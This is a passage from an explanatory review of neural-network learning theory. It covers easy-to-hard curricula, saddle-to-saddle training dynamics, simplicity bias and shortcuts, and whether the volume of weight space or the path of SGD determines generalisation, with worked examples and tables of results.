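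The same format helped with parity and addition. Transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits generalized to 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed. For addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18, and another, which used a less natural way of writing the input, generalized from 4 to 26. The designers had to choose a suitable state and update rule for each task.

### Easier examples

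In the leap results of Abbe and colleagues, adding simpler terms to a target makes the target easier to learn, much as intermediate labels do. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, kept each target the same and added easier examples. Their task combines facts in the prompt with facts that the network must store in its weights. For example, given that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a model can work out when John plays only if it already knows that quarterbacks play football. The formal version has N objects and k hidden permutations (rules that send each object to an object, with no two sent to the same one). The prompt supplies k more permutations and a starting object. The network must apply the hidden and given permutations in alternation and name the final object.

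A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent this. Its first layer computes one hidden step followed by one given step, and each later layer combines two results from the previous layer, so four layers cover eight such pairs of steps.

If all the training examples have full length, however, a statistical query learner needs either a number of queries or a precision exponential in k. This suggests that gradient descent needs exponentially many examples or exponential running time. An incomplete solution gives little signal. If a learner knows seven of eight hidden permutations and guesses the last at random, its answer is right only about one time in N, the same as chance.

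Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent needs a number of examples only polynomial in N and k when the training data includes shorter examples, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k pairs of permutations. The shorter examples are necessary, but the result holds whether training starts with them or mixes all lengths together.

This may explain why results on curricula, which present easy examples before hard ones, seem to disagree. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard training with random ordering in language models trained further on synthetic deduction problems. With the same training budget, the curriculum had no consistent advantage, either in training on worked examples or in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Random ordering still includes the easy problems, so this result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' theorem. The models had also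 already learned a great deal before the experiment.

Ordering did matter in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), which trained transformers on sequences generated by several recurrence rules. Adding the rules one at a time worked in cases where training on all of them together failed. With this curriculum, two-layer networks learned up to 5 rules and four-layer networks up to 10. Accuracy on the first rule dropped when the second was added, then recovered with further training. A mixture of these rules may not offer the same easy starting point, because the rules are not shorter versions of one long task.

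Other theorems give large savings for curricula under specific assumptions. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) considers K tasks of increasing difficulty and a number C, which measures how poorly a model trained on one task covers good answers to the next. Training on the tasks in order does not save data, but it reduces computation by a factor on the order of C^(K−1)/K. For C = 10 and K = 5, this is 2,000, up to a constant. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) presents an algorithm that can learn a T-step process with a number of examples and queries that grows more slowly than any power of T. The algorithm builds on a method that can already learn single steps to some extent.

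### Finding the steps from rewards alone

Easy examples can also let a network discover useful intermediate steps without labels for them. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the input lists the links of two separate chains and a starting vertex. The network writes vertices until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward only if that chain contains the starting vertex.

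Under standard complexity assumptions, a fixed-depth transformer can't answer in one step when the chains are long enough. If it can write intermediate vertices, many procedures earn nearly the full reward. For example, it can follow the links directly, or wander back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that, for a simplified one-layer transformer, reinforcement learning finds the direct route in polynomial time if enough examples start near the end of a chain. The network then handles longer routes than those in its training data. If such examples are too rare, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. They report supporting experiments on mathematics with Qwen language models.

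This seems to conflict with the failure of agnostic scratchpads, which also receive a signal only from the final answer. The training data can explain why the results differ. When the start is one link from the end, that link alone reveals the answer, so a mixture with enough of these examples has low globality. The cycle task has no such easy cases.

### Width and lucky starts

A wider network has more neurons with different random starting weights, so it is more likely that some start close to something useful. Frankle and Carbin (2018) popularized this idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained image classifiers, removed the weights that ended up smallest, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. Subnetworks with 10–20% of the weights or fewer could match the full network's accuracy. With new random starting weights, the same subnetworks learned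 more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that might have lucky initial weights. Their experiments show that such subnetworks exist, but finding them required training the full network first. The experiments don't show that the full network succeeds because of one of these subnetworks. For deeper networks, Frankle and colleagues later had to reset the weights to values from shortly after the start of training. In those cases, the random initial weights were not enough without some early training.

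Sparse parity allows a more direct test. In the trade-off that Edelman and colleagues describe among width, data, training time and luck, a small network with little data and few steps can succeed only rarely. They also tried sparse starting weights, which connect each neuron to only a few randomly chosen inputs. Suppose 3 of 50 bits matter and each neuron starts with 10 inputs. The chance that a given neuron has all three relevant bits is

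(10 · 9 · 8)/(50 · 49 · 48) ≈ 0.6%

Suppose the correct output depends on three of 50 inputs, and each neuron starts out connected to 10 inputs chosen at random. A neuron whose 10 inputs include all three relevant ones has only 120 possible sets of three to distinguish, instead of 19,600. At least one such neuron exists in about 46% of networks with 100 neurons and 99.8% of networks with 1,000. Edelman and colleagues found that wide, sparsely initialised networks also needed less data on some ordinary tabular classification tasks.

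The benefit of width depends on how training uses the data. With fresh examples at every step, Barak and colleagues found that extra width stopped helping beyond some point. When examples are limited, a neuron with a lucky start is more valuable because it can find the relevant bits from less data, and a wider network is more likely to contain one. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with repeated examples, adding attention heads helped more than adding layers. One possible explanation is that each head is another chance to find the right positions, though they did not test this. Extra chances help only if some start leads to the algorithm. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on long sums, no single-layer network succeeded, whatever its random seed.

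## In what order are structures learned, and does the order limit the result?

When a task has several parts, a network often learns them one after another. Its loss stays almost flat, drops quickly, and then flattens again. The staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues produce this pattern because each term the network learns makes the next one easier to find. Networks also learn in stages on tasks without this built-in order, and we can solve the simplest case exactly.

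### A linear network learns its strongest mode first

Take a network with one input x, one hidden neuron that applies no nonlinear function, and one output. It has two weights, u and v, and computes uvx. If the target is sx and x² averages 1, the loss is ½(s − uv)². With a very small learning rate, gradient descent follows a nearly smooth path called gradient flow:

du/dt = v(s − uv)

dv/dt = u(s − uv)

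Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. When u and v are zero, both rates are zero, but if s is positive, raising both weights together would lower the loss. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and the weights change slowly when training starts near it.

The squares u² and v² grow at the same rate, so weights that start out equal, or balanced, stay equal. If a = uv is the strength of the connection, then

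da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

At first a grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, then it levels off as it approaches s. If a starts at a₀, the connection reaches half its final strength at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

A linear network with many inputs and outputs contains several such connections. The correlations between its inputs and target outputs form a matrix, which a singular value decomposition splits into modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with some strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the weights start out balanced and aligned with the modes, each mode follows the equation above independently. Here are two modes that both start at a = 0.0001:

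| Time | Mode with s = 4 | Mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The stronger mode is half learned at about t = 1.3 and the weaker one at about t = 4.6. In between, the network stays for a while near a second saddle, where it has fitted the stronger mode but has barely begun to fit the weaker one. There, a single hidden neuron could compute nearly the same function, however many the network has. If both modes start at 10⁻⁸ instead, the times become 2.5 and 9.2, so the gap between them roughly doubles.

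Weights that start out random soon align with the modes. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, analysed the equations that approximate training near the origin, starting from random weights of size ε. By the time the weights along the strongest mode have grown to about 1, those along the next mode are about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.01 and strengths s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 1, that is 0.03. If s₂ were 3.6, the weights along the second mode would already have reached 0.63, and the two modes would emerge almost together.

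### Invariant manifolds

Two neurons that start with identical weights stay identical, so together they do the work of one. The weight settings with this property form an invariant manifold, a surface in weight space that gradient flow never leaves once it is on it. Zhang and colleagues list several kinds:

| Type of unit | Relation that training preserves | What "simple" means |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Two units have equal weights | Fewer distinct units |
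| Outputs zero when its incoming weights are zero | All of one unit's weights are zero | Fewer active units, such as attention heads |
| ReLU neuron | One neuron's weights are a positive multiple of another's | Fewer kinks, where the function changes slope |
| Linear neuron | One neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the others' | Lower rank, meaning fewer independent modes |

They also proved that for any point where a narrow network's gradient is zero, a wider network has zero-gradient points at which it computes the same function. One way to construct them is to add neurons whose weights are all zero. These points are usually saddles, because changing the extra neurons' weights can lower the loss further. A network can therefore move from a saddle where it uses one unit, along a manifold where it uses two, to another saddle where it uses two.

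These saddles and manifolds exist in fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including those of deep networks. The argument that training passes from one to the next is partly heuristic and covers only certain two-layer networks. For linear networks, it relies on some modes growing faster than others. In a simplified form of attention that doesn't turn scores into percentages, some units grow faster because they start out larger.

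When units grow according to dv/dt = v², a small head start can become a large lead. A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, while a unit that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.08 by then. Under exponential growth, the second unit would still be 90% as large as the first.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions based on this difference in simulations. More attention heads shortened the plateaus because the largest starting values were closer together, whereas extra width had little effect in linear networks. Giving all modes the same strength removed every plateau after the first in linear networks but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

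Networks that use the smooth function tanh are an exception. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so the neurons first align as they would in a linear network. But when the weights grow, neurons with proportional weights no longer stay proportional. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't expect these networks to move from saddle to saddle in general. Large random weights also usually prevent it, because they start far from the relevant manifolds. (A later section covers the scale of the starting weights.)

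In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) studied two-layer networks with a broad class of smooth activation functions. They proved that all manifolds that are invariant for every dataset and loss function come from symmetries of the network, such as the freedom to swap two neurons. The result excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The architecture thus restricts the paths that training can take, but the data and starting weights still determine which path it follows.

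### The first escape in deeper networks

In a deep ReLU network with small starting weights, training begins near the saddle at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the directions in which the weights can leave this saddle. In an escape direction, the weights grow without changing their proportions, and the optimal escape direction is the one in which they grow fastest.

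They proved that in the optimal direction, layers far from the input are close to rank one. A rank-one layer reduces everything it receives to a single number and passes on multiples of that number. To measure closeness, they used singular values, which give the strength with which a matrix transmits each of its independent patterns. In layer ℓ, the share of the total squared strength that lies outside the strongest pattern is at most

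8c/(√ℓ − c)

where c depends on the data and the escape speed. This bound shrinks slowly with depth. Even if c is only 2, it rules nothing out until after layer 324.

Bantzis and colleagues saw the effect at a much smaller depth, in a six-layer network trained on handwritten digits. After the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second emerged towards the end of training.

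The first layers can have a rank above one. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle and gave neighbouring points opposite labels. For a three-layer network, the best escape direction with only rank-one layers has a speed of about 0.414, but a first layer of rank two allows a speed of 0.5. In the experiments, wider networks found this faster direction more often. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that wide networks generally find the optimal direction, although in the worst case this might require exponentially many neurons.

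Less is known about the later saddles. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied saddles at which some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. They proved that a network that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while its small weights settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then left the saddle and approached another with more active neurons. They say that proving the whole sequence for deeper networks remains an open problem.

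### How long the first plateau lasts

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a deep network takes to leave its first saddle. In their model, the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. The escape time depends much more on r than on the total number of layers.

A chain of single linear neurons shows why. The gradient for each small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights. If all r weights equal w and the remaining layers pass the signal on unchanged, then at first

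dw/dt ≈ Γw^(r − 1)

where Γ measures the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. For Γ = 1, the time it takes w to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 is:

| Number of small layers | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 4 | 4,950 |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the waiting time depends on ε in the same way for nonlinear networks of any fixed width. With r small layers, it stays bounded for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like ε^(−(r − 2)) for r ≥ 3. Their proof assumes gradient flow on the squared loss, a single output, and a smooth activation function that is zero at zero and rises there, which includes tanh but not ReLU.

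The theorem also requires Γ to be positive. For a parity of two or more bits, Γ is zero, so the theory doesn't cover the plateaus in the parity experiments.

A network can learn several of a target's features in one escape from a saddle. Rawal and DeWeese showed that when the network has one output, all the features that contribute to the linear correlation leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. Similarly, a linear network with one output has only one mode to learn.

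### When the first feature is enough

In the two-mode example, the order of learning doesn't affect the final function, because the loss can't reach zero until the network has learned both modes. The order only affects what is missing if training stops early. If training stopped at t = 2, the network would have learned almost none of the weaker mode.

The order matters more when one feature is enough to fit the data. Suppose a network computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where each strength, a₁ or a₂, is again the product of two balanced weights. The only training example has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and a target of 2. The network could fit this example with only the first input (a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0), only the second (a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1), or a mixture of the two.

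If both strengths start at 0.0001, a₂ grows twice as fast in percentage terms because its input is twice as large. By the time a₂ has grown almost 10,000-fold to 0.995, a₁ has grown about 100-fold to 0.01. The output is now correct, so both gradients are zero and learning stops. The first input could have fitted the example by itself, but the network hardly uses it.

Pesme and Flammarion (2023) proved a general version in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own pair of weights, as in this example. They described the full path of training on squared loss in the limit where the starting weights approach zero, including every saddle and the time of every jump. Among the solutions that fit best, training ends at the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. In the example, that sum is 1 if the network uses only the second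 input and 2 if it uses only the first.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an extreme form of this preference in nonlinear networks. They built datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. They called a feature simpler if it could separate the classes with fewer linear pieces. After training, they randomised either the simple feature or the complex ones and scored how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

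The score fell to about 0.5 without the simple feature and stayed at 1.00 without the complex ones. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on artificial data, and in modern convolutional networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph. The networks did not use the complex features, which would have served as a backup if the simple one became unreliable. But the simple feature was always right in the training data, so the networks could fit that data without the others.

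Learning order can also affect how strongly a network represents the features it learns. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features and tried to give each the same role in the task. Simpler features and those learned first tended to have stronger representations in a network's activations, even when it had learned all the features equally well. A researcher who ranks features by the strength of their representations could therefore overestimate the importance of those learned early.

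### More data can change which feature wins

A shortcut is an easy cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a network trained to tell water birds from land birds can do well by checking whether the background contains water. Unlike the simple features in Shah and colleagues' datasets, such a cue is usually wrong on some training examples.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice between features as a problem of sending data cheaply. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the photographs, and the sender has to transmit the labels. The sender first describes a model p and then sends whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the labels from the model's predictions. Apart from a part that is the same for every model, the expected cost is

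L(p) + N · D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with a perfect predictor. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the discussion of prediction.) The theory predicts that a network will choose the model with the lowest total cost. With invented numbers for the bird task:

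| What the model uses | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per label | Cheapest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.21 | Up to 5,000 examples |
| The bird itself | 1,100 | 0.01 | 5,000 to 200,000 examples |
| The bird and detailed clues to where the photograph was taken | 3,100 | 0 | More than 200,000 examples |

More data can make a network more or less robust. As data increases, the learner first switches from using the shortcut to recognizing the bird, because the shortcut's errors add up. With still more data, even a tiny gain in accuracy is enough to favor a model that also uses the location clues. That model predicts best on photographs from the same places but may fail in new ones.

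Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit's shape, while colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A small watermark was a third cue, which was hard to use because the network had to memorise many patterns. They report that as the training set grew, the networks switched between cues in the order the theory predicted.

The account also fits Shah and colleagues' results. If two features both predict perfectly, D is zero for both, so no amount of data justifies the more complex one. It only partly fits Paren's experiments with competing parities, because fresh data helped MLPs learn the more reliable parity but often made transformers worse.

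One reason may be that the theory leaves out the path of training. It describes an ideal learner that always finds the optimal model, but a real network might be unable to reach it in the available time. L also depends on the learning algorithm, so a feature can have a low L for one network and a high L for another. A preference for simple functions also need not come from learning them first, since networks with random weights already tend to compute them.

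### Structures that appear and then vanish

Training can also remove a structure that it has built. Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two inputs, where the correct strengths are −0.2 and 2. With very small starting weights, the network jumps through these values:

(0, 0) → (0.2, 0) → (0, 1.6) → (−0.2, 2)

The first input should have a negative strength, but because it is correlated with the second, it predicts the output best on its own with a positive strength. The network therefore learns a positive strength first. Once the network starts to use the second input, the first input's strength drops back to zero and later becomes negative. The early positive strength improved predictions before the network used the second input, but it does not affect the final function.

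Transformers can learn one way of solving a task and then lose it as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that allowed two strategies. A network could work out the answer from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning, or recall an answer stored in its weights. Across a range of model sizes and datasets, in-context learning often emerged first and then disappeared as the networks came to rely on stored answers.

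The training loss fell throughout, so monitoring it would not have shown that the network was losing an ability. Stopping midway would have produced a network with a different algorithm from the final one. Grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, also involves a late change, but that change improves performance on new inputs.

It is unclear how far language models also lose in-context learning during training. In Singh and colleagues' data, answers stored in the weights could fully replace in-context learning. Ordinary text often introduces names and facts that a model has never seen, and stored answers can't help predict their later appearances. Some in-context learning therefore remains useful for lowering the training loss.

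A network may need some temporary structure to find the final algorithm. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) examines this for sparse parities, using an idealised learner that receives noisy gradients. A small network can compute the parity once the k relevant bits are known, but the learner needs a more varied set of neurons to discover which of the D bits are relevant. The paper measures this variety by effective width, the number of independent patterns needed to approximate the neurons' activity.

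If the starting weights are all positive or zero, the effective width multiplied by the number of fresh examples must be on the order of D^(k−1), apart from logarithmic factors, where D is the input length and k is the number of relevant bits. For three relevant bits, doubling the input length therefore requires about four times the width, four times the examples, or some combination of the two. Once the learner has found the relevant bits, it no longer needs most of this variety. A network could therefore become more complex before it becomes simpler, although the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training removes the extra structure.

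## Does the volume of weight space or the path of training decide the result?

In the previous section's two-input example, a network with inputs of 1 and 2 had to output 2, and training from tiny weights left the first input with a strength of only about 0.01. If we instead draw both strengths uniformly between −2 and 2 and keep only the pairs that fit the example almost exactly, the first strength is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. It falls within 0.1 of zero only 5% of the time, so gradient descent found an unusual solution among those that fit.

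According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise well fill most of the low-loss region in practical networks, so almost any search that reaches this region would find such weights. Gradient descent would then matter mainly because it is fast. Opponents hold that most weights that fit the data generalise worse than the ones gradient descent finds, so the path of training must partly explain why trained networks generalise well.

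The "volume" of a region of weight space here means the probability that a single draw from the distribution of starting weights lands in it.

### What random networks compute

Every setting of the weights gives a function, and a function's probability is the total volume of the settings that give it. These probabilities form the function prior, which describes how likely a network is to compute each function before any training.

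The prior can be worked out by hand for a single neuron that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, with two input bits and two weights from the same Gaussian.

| Function | Condition on the weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| x₁ or x₂ | Both positive | 1/4 |
| Copy x₁ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| Copy x₂ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
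| x₁ but not x₂ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| x₂ but not x₁ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |

The neuron is equally likely to output 1 on zero, one, two or three of the four inputs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues cite their earlier proof that all possible counts are equally likely for such a neuron with any number of input bits. With seven bits, the neuron therefore has a 1/128 probability of outputting 0 on every input. If coin tosses decided the outputs for the 127 inputs that contain a 1, that probability would be about one in 10³⁸.

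For deeper networks, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a result from algorithmic information theory. It gives an upper limit on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b do not depend on f. If a = 1, a function that needs 20 more bits has an upper limit on its probability about a million times lower. A map that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy this limit, so the limit doesn't prove a bias toward simple functions. The evidence for that bias comes from sampling small networks and from calculations for larger ones.

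Mingard and colleagues cite work showing that the bias toward simple functions fades in deep tanh networks when the weights are large. The bias also helps only with data that simple functions describe. Random transformers are similarly biased toward functions with low sensitivity, and when input length is unlimited, functions such as parity occupy zero volume in their weight space.

### Counting how often SGD finds each function

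A bias in random networks could disappear during training. To test this, Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD finds a function with how often random weights would produce it, given that they fit the training data. This second quantity is the Bayesian posterior. For a function f that fits the data S, it is

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Functions that don't fit get zero.

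The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each image labeled odd or even. Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images. They did this a million times from new random weights, stopping each run when the network first classified every training image correctly. After each run, they recorded the network's predictions on 100 other images and treated the pattern of predictions as one function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns, and they counted how often each pattern appeared.

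Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 labels was infeasible, so the researchers approximated the posterior. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a random network is a Gaussian process, which means that its outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The correlations between these outputs can be calculated. With squared loss, the researchers could condition this distribution on the training labels and sample from it, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, required a second approximation called expectation propagation.

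The two methods agreed closely under squared loss. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both, and the estimates for these functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks, for an LSTM on film reviews and for several variants of SGD. The match was much weaker when they gave 20% of the training images random labels and tested on 50 images:

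| | True labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error, optimiser | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Test error, Gaussian process | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of the optimiser's probability on functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |
| Share of the Gaussian process's probability on these functions | 99.96% | 99.3% |

Their explanation is that the probability of SGD ending at a function depends on that function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. If one function has a trillion times the volume of another, its basin is probably larger too, whatever the details of the path. Random labels make the volumes less unequal, so those details matter more.

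On clean data, the patterns took up very unequal volumes of weight space. More than half of the 10³⁰ patterns get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. Yet both methods mostly produced patterns with few errors. Counting possible functions without weighting them by volume would lead us to expect about 50 errors. This bears on the counting arguments about AI goals in a later section.

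In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that the approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers for this reason, but they also cite a study that approximated finite networks by random sampling and found larger differences.

The agreement is also less detailed than it might seem from the figure of 10³⁰ functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a pattern of errors is close to a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that misclassify each image at similar rates will therefore give similar probabilities to the patterns. The similarity is real, but it amounts to agreement on about 100 numbers. The experiment also can't measure functions that SGD finds less than about once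 in a million runs.

Mingard and colleagues claim only that the function prior explains why networks generalise at all. They accept that batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimiser make smaller differences that matter in practice. (The next section covers how far the starting bias survives these choices.)

### Guess and check

Guess and check is a more direct test that avoids the infinite-width approximation. A researcher draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until it does. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Loss landscapes are all you need*, the paper that named the volume hypothesis. They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks with the same normalised loss, and concluded that the bias of SGD was secondary.

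Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights were drawn from the range −1 to 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting distribution, which uses smaller weights in wider layers, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guess and check did not benefit, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class a ReLU network predicts.

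The size of the starting weights affects where SGD stops. Let m be the network's score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.27 when m = 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ when m = 20. Large starting weights produce such large scores that the gradient almost vanishes once the network classifies every training image correctly, so training effectively stops just after it reaches the low-loss region.

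Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data perfectly. Further training improved the networks' test accuracy in almost every case. This is strong evidence that, for these tasks, the networks SGD tends to find occupy a small part of the region of weight space that fits the training data.

Wider layers improved SGD but left guess and check roughly unchanged, and didn't change the chance that a random network fitted the data. Extra depth made guess and check worse and made SGD either worse or no better. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Chiang, Ni and colleagues had reported that width helps guess and check, but that result depended on how they corrected the loss for the size of the weights. Another correction, based on how quickly the output changes with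 the input, reversed the conclusion.

These results all come from two-class tasks with at most 32 training images. A random function fits 32 labels with a probability of one in 4.3 billion. Random networks can do better, but the number of guesses needed still rises exponentially with the number of images. Peleg and Hein say they don't consider depth harmful in general.

### Wide networks and deep networks

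In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that the volume hypothesis fails for certain wide networks and holds for certain deep ones. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network represents a matrix as a product of weight matrices. The learner is given measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, and has to predict other measurements.

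Suppose we know that three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 0.5. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the fourth entry must also be 0.5. But in a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, and as the width grows, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Guess and check can then find a product that matches the three known entries, but its fourth entry is no more likely to be near 0.5 than it would be without any data.

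The first theorem shows that, for Gaussian weights and layers of width k, the probability that guess and check generalises well differs from that of a single random draw by at most a constant divided by √k. In contrast, an earlier theorem that Alexander and colleagues cite shows that gradient descent from very small weights recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear version of the problem. This fits the order in which linear networks learn when trained from small weights. They learn the strongest modes first, so their rank stays low for as long as the data allow.

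Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one before it has seen any data. If it matches the three known entries, the fourth is then likely to be close to 0.5 as well. The second theorem shows that the probability of a poor result falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of layers. (It assumes measurements that mix the entries, such as random weighted sums, instead of single entries.)

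Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements. Guess and check fell to chance level as the networks got wider, and improved as they got deeper, up to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh networks, but less well with a variant of ReLU that the theorems don't cover.

Both theorems are about a simplified model. The width theorem covers linear and tanh networks but not ReLU, and it holds the required training loss fixed as the width grows. The depth theorem covers only linear networks with a rank-one target and weights rescaled so that their product has length one. Alexander and colleagues regard their width theorem as the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent. It shows that the volume hypothesis doesn't always hold, but it doesn't show how well the hypothesis describes an image classifier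 or a language model.

### Why more data should help guess and check

Other researchers avoided guessing by estimating the volume of weights at each test accuracy. An early study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), did this for a small network that classified points on spirals. Among the weights that fitted the training data, the largest volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the network's depth.

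Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, using a method from physics that simulates the weights as moving particles. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), networks from the largest volume at low training loss generalised as well as or better than networks trained with carefully tuned SGD on many tasks. In one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

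This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues used much larger training sets, and Pakman and colleagues suspected that this explained the different results. A short calculation, similar in approach to earlier theoretical work they cite, shows why the amount of data should matter.

Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target exactly. A network that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits n random examples with a probability below 0.9ⁿ. Among the random networks that fit all the examples, the average share of such poor networks is therefore at most

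0.9ⁿ/p

Suppose p is one in a million. With 100 examples the limit is about 27, which rules out nothing because a share can't exceed 1. With 200 examples the limit is below 0.001, so guess and check almost always returns a network that is right on at least 90% of inputs. The number of examples guess and check needs grows only with log(1/p), so it needs few for a simple target with a large p.

The calculation allows any number of draws, and a target such as a large parity would need an astronomical number. The volume hypothesis also concerns only runs that reach low loss, so it can't predict which functions training can find in a reasonable time.

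### Measuring the volume at each accuracy

Pakman and colleagues tested the intermediate range with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. They used small convolutional networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. For each training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with those accuracies.

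Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, starts from the guess that every combination of accuracies is equally common and corrects it during a random walk:

1. Flip a few of the weights, between three and nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
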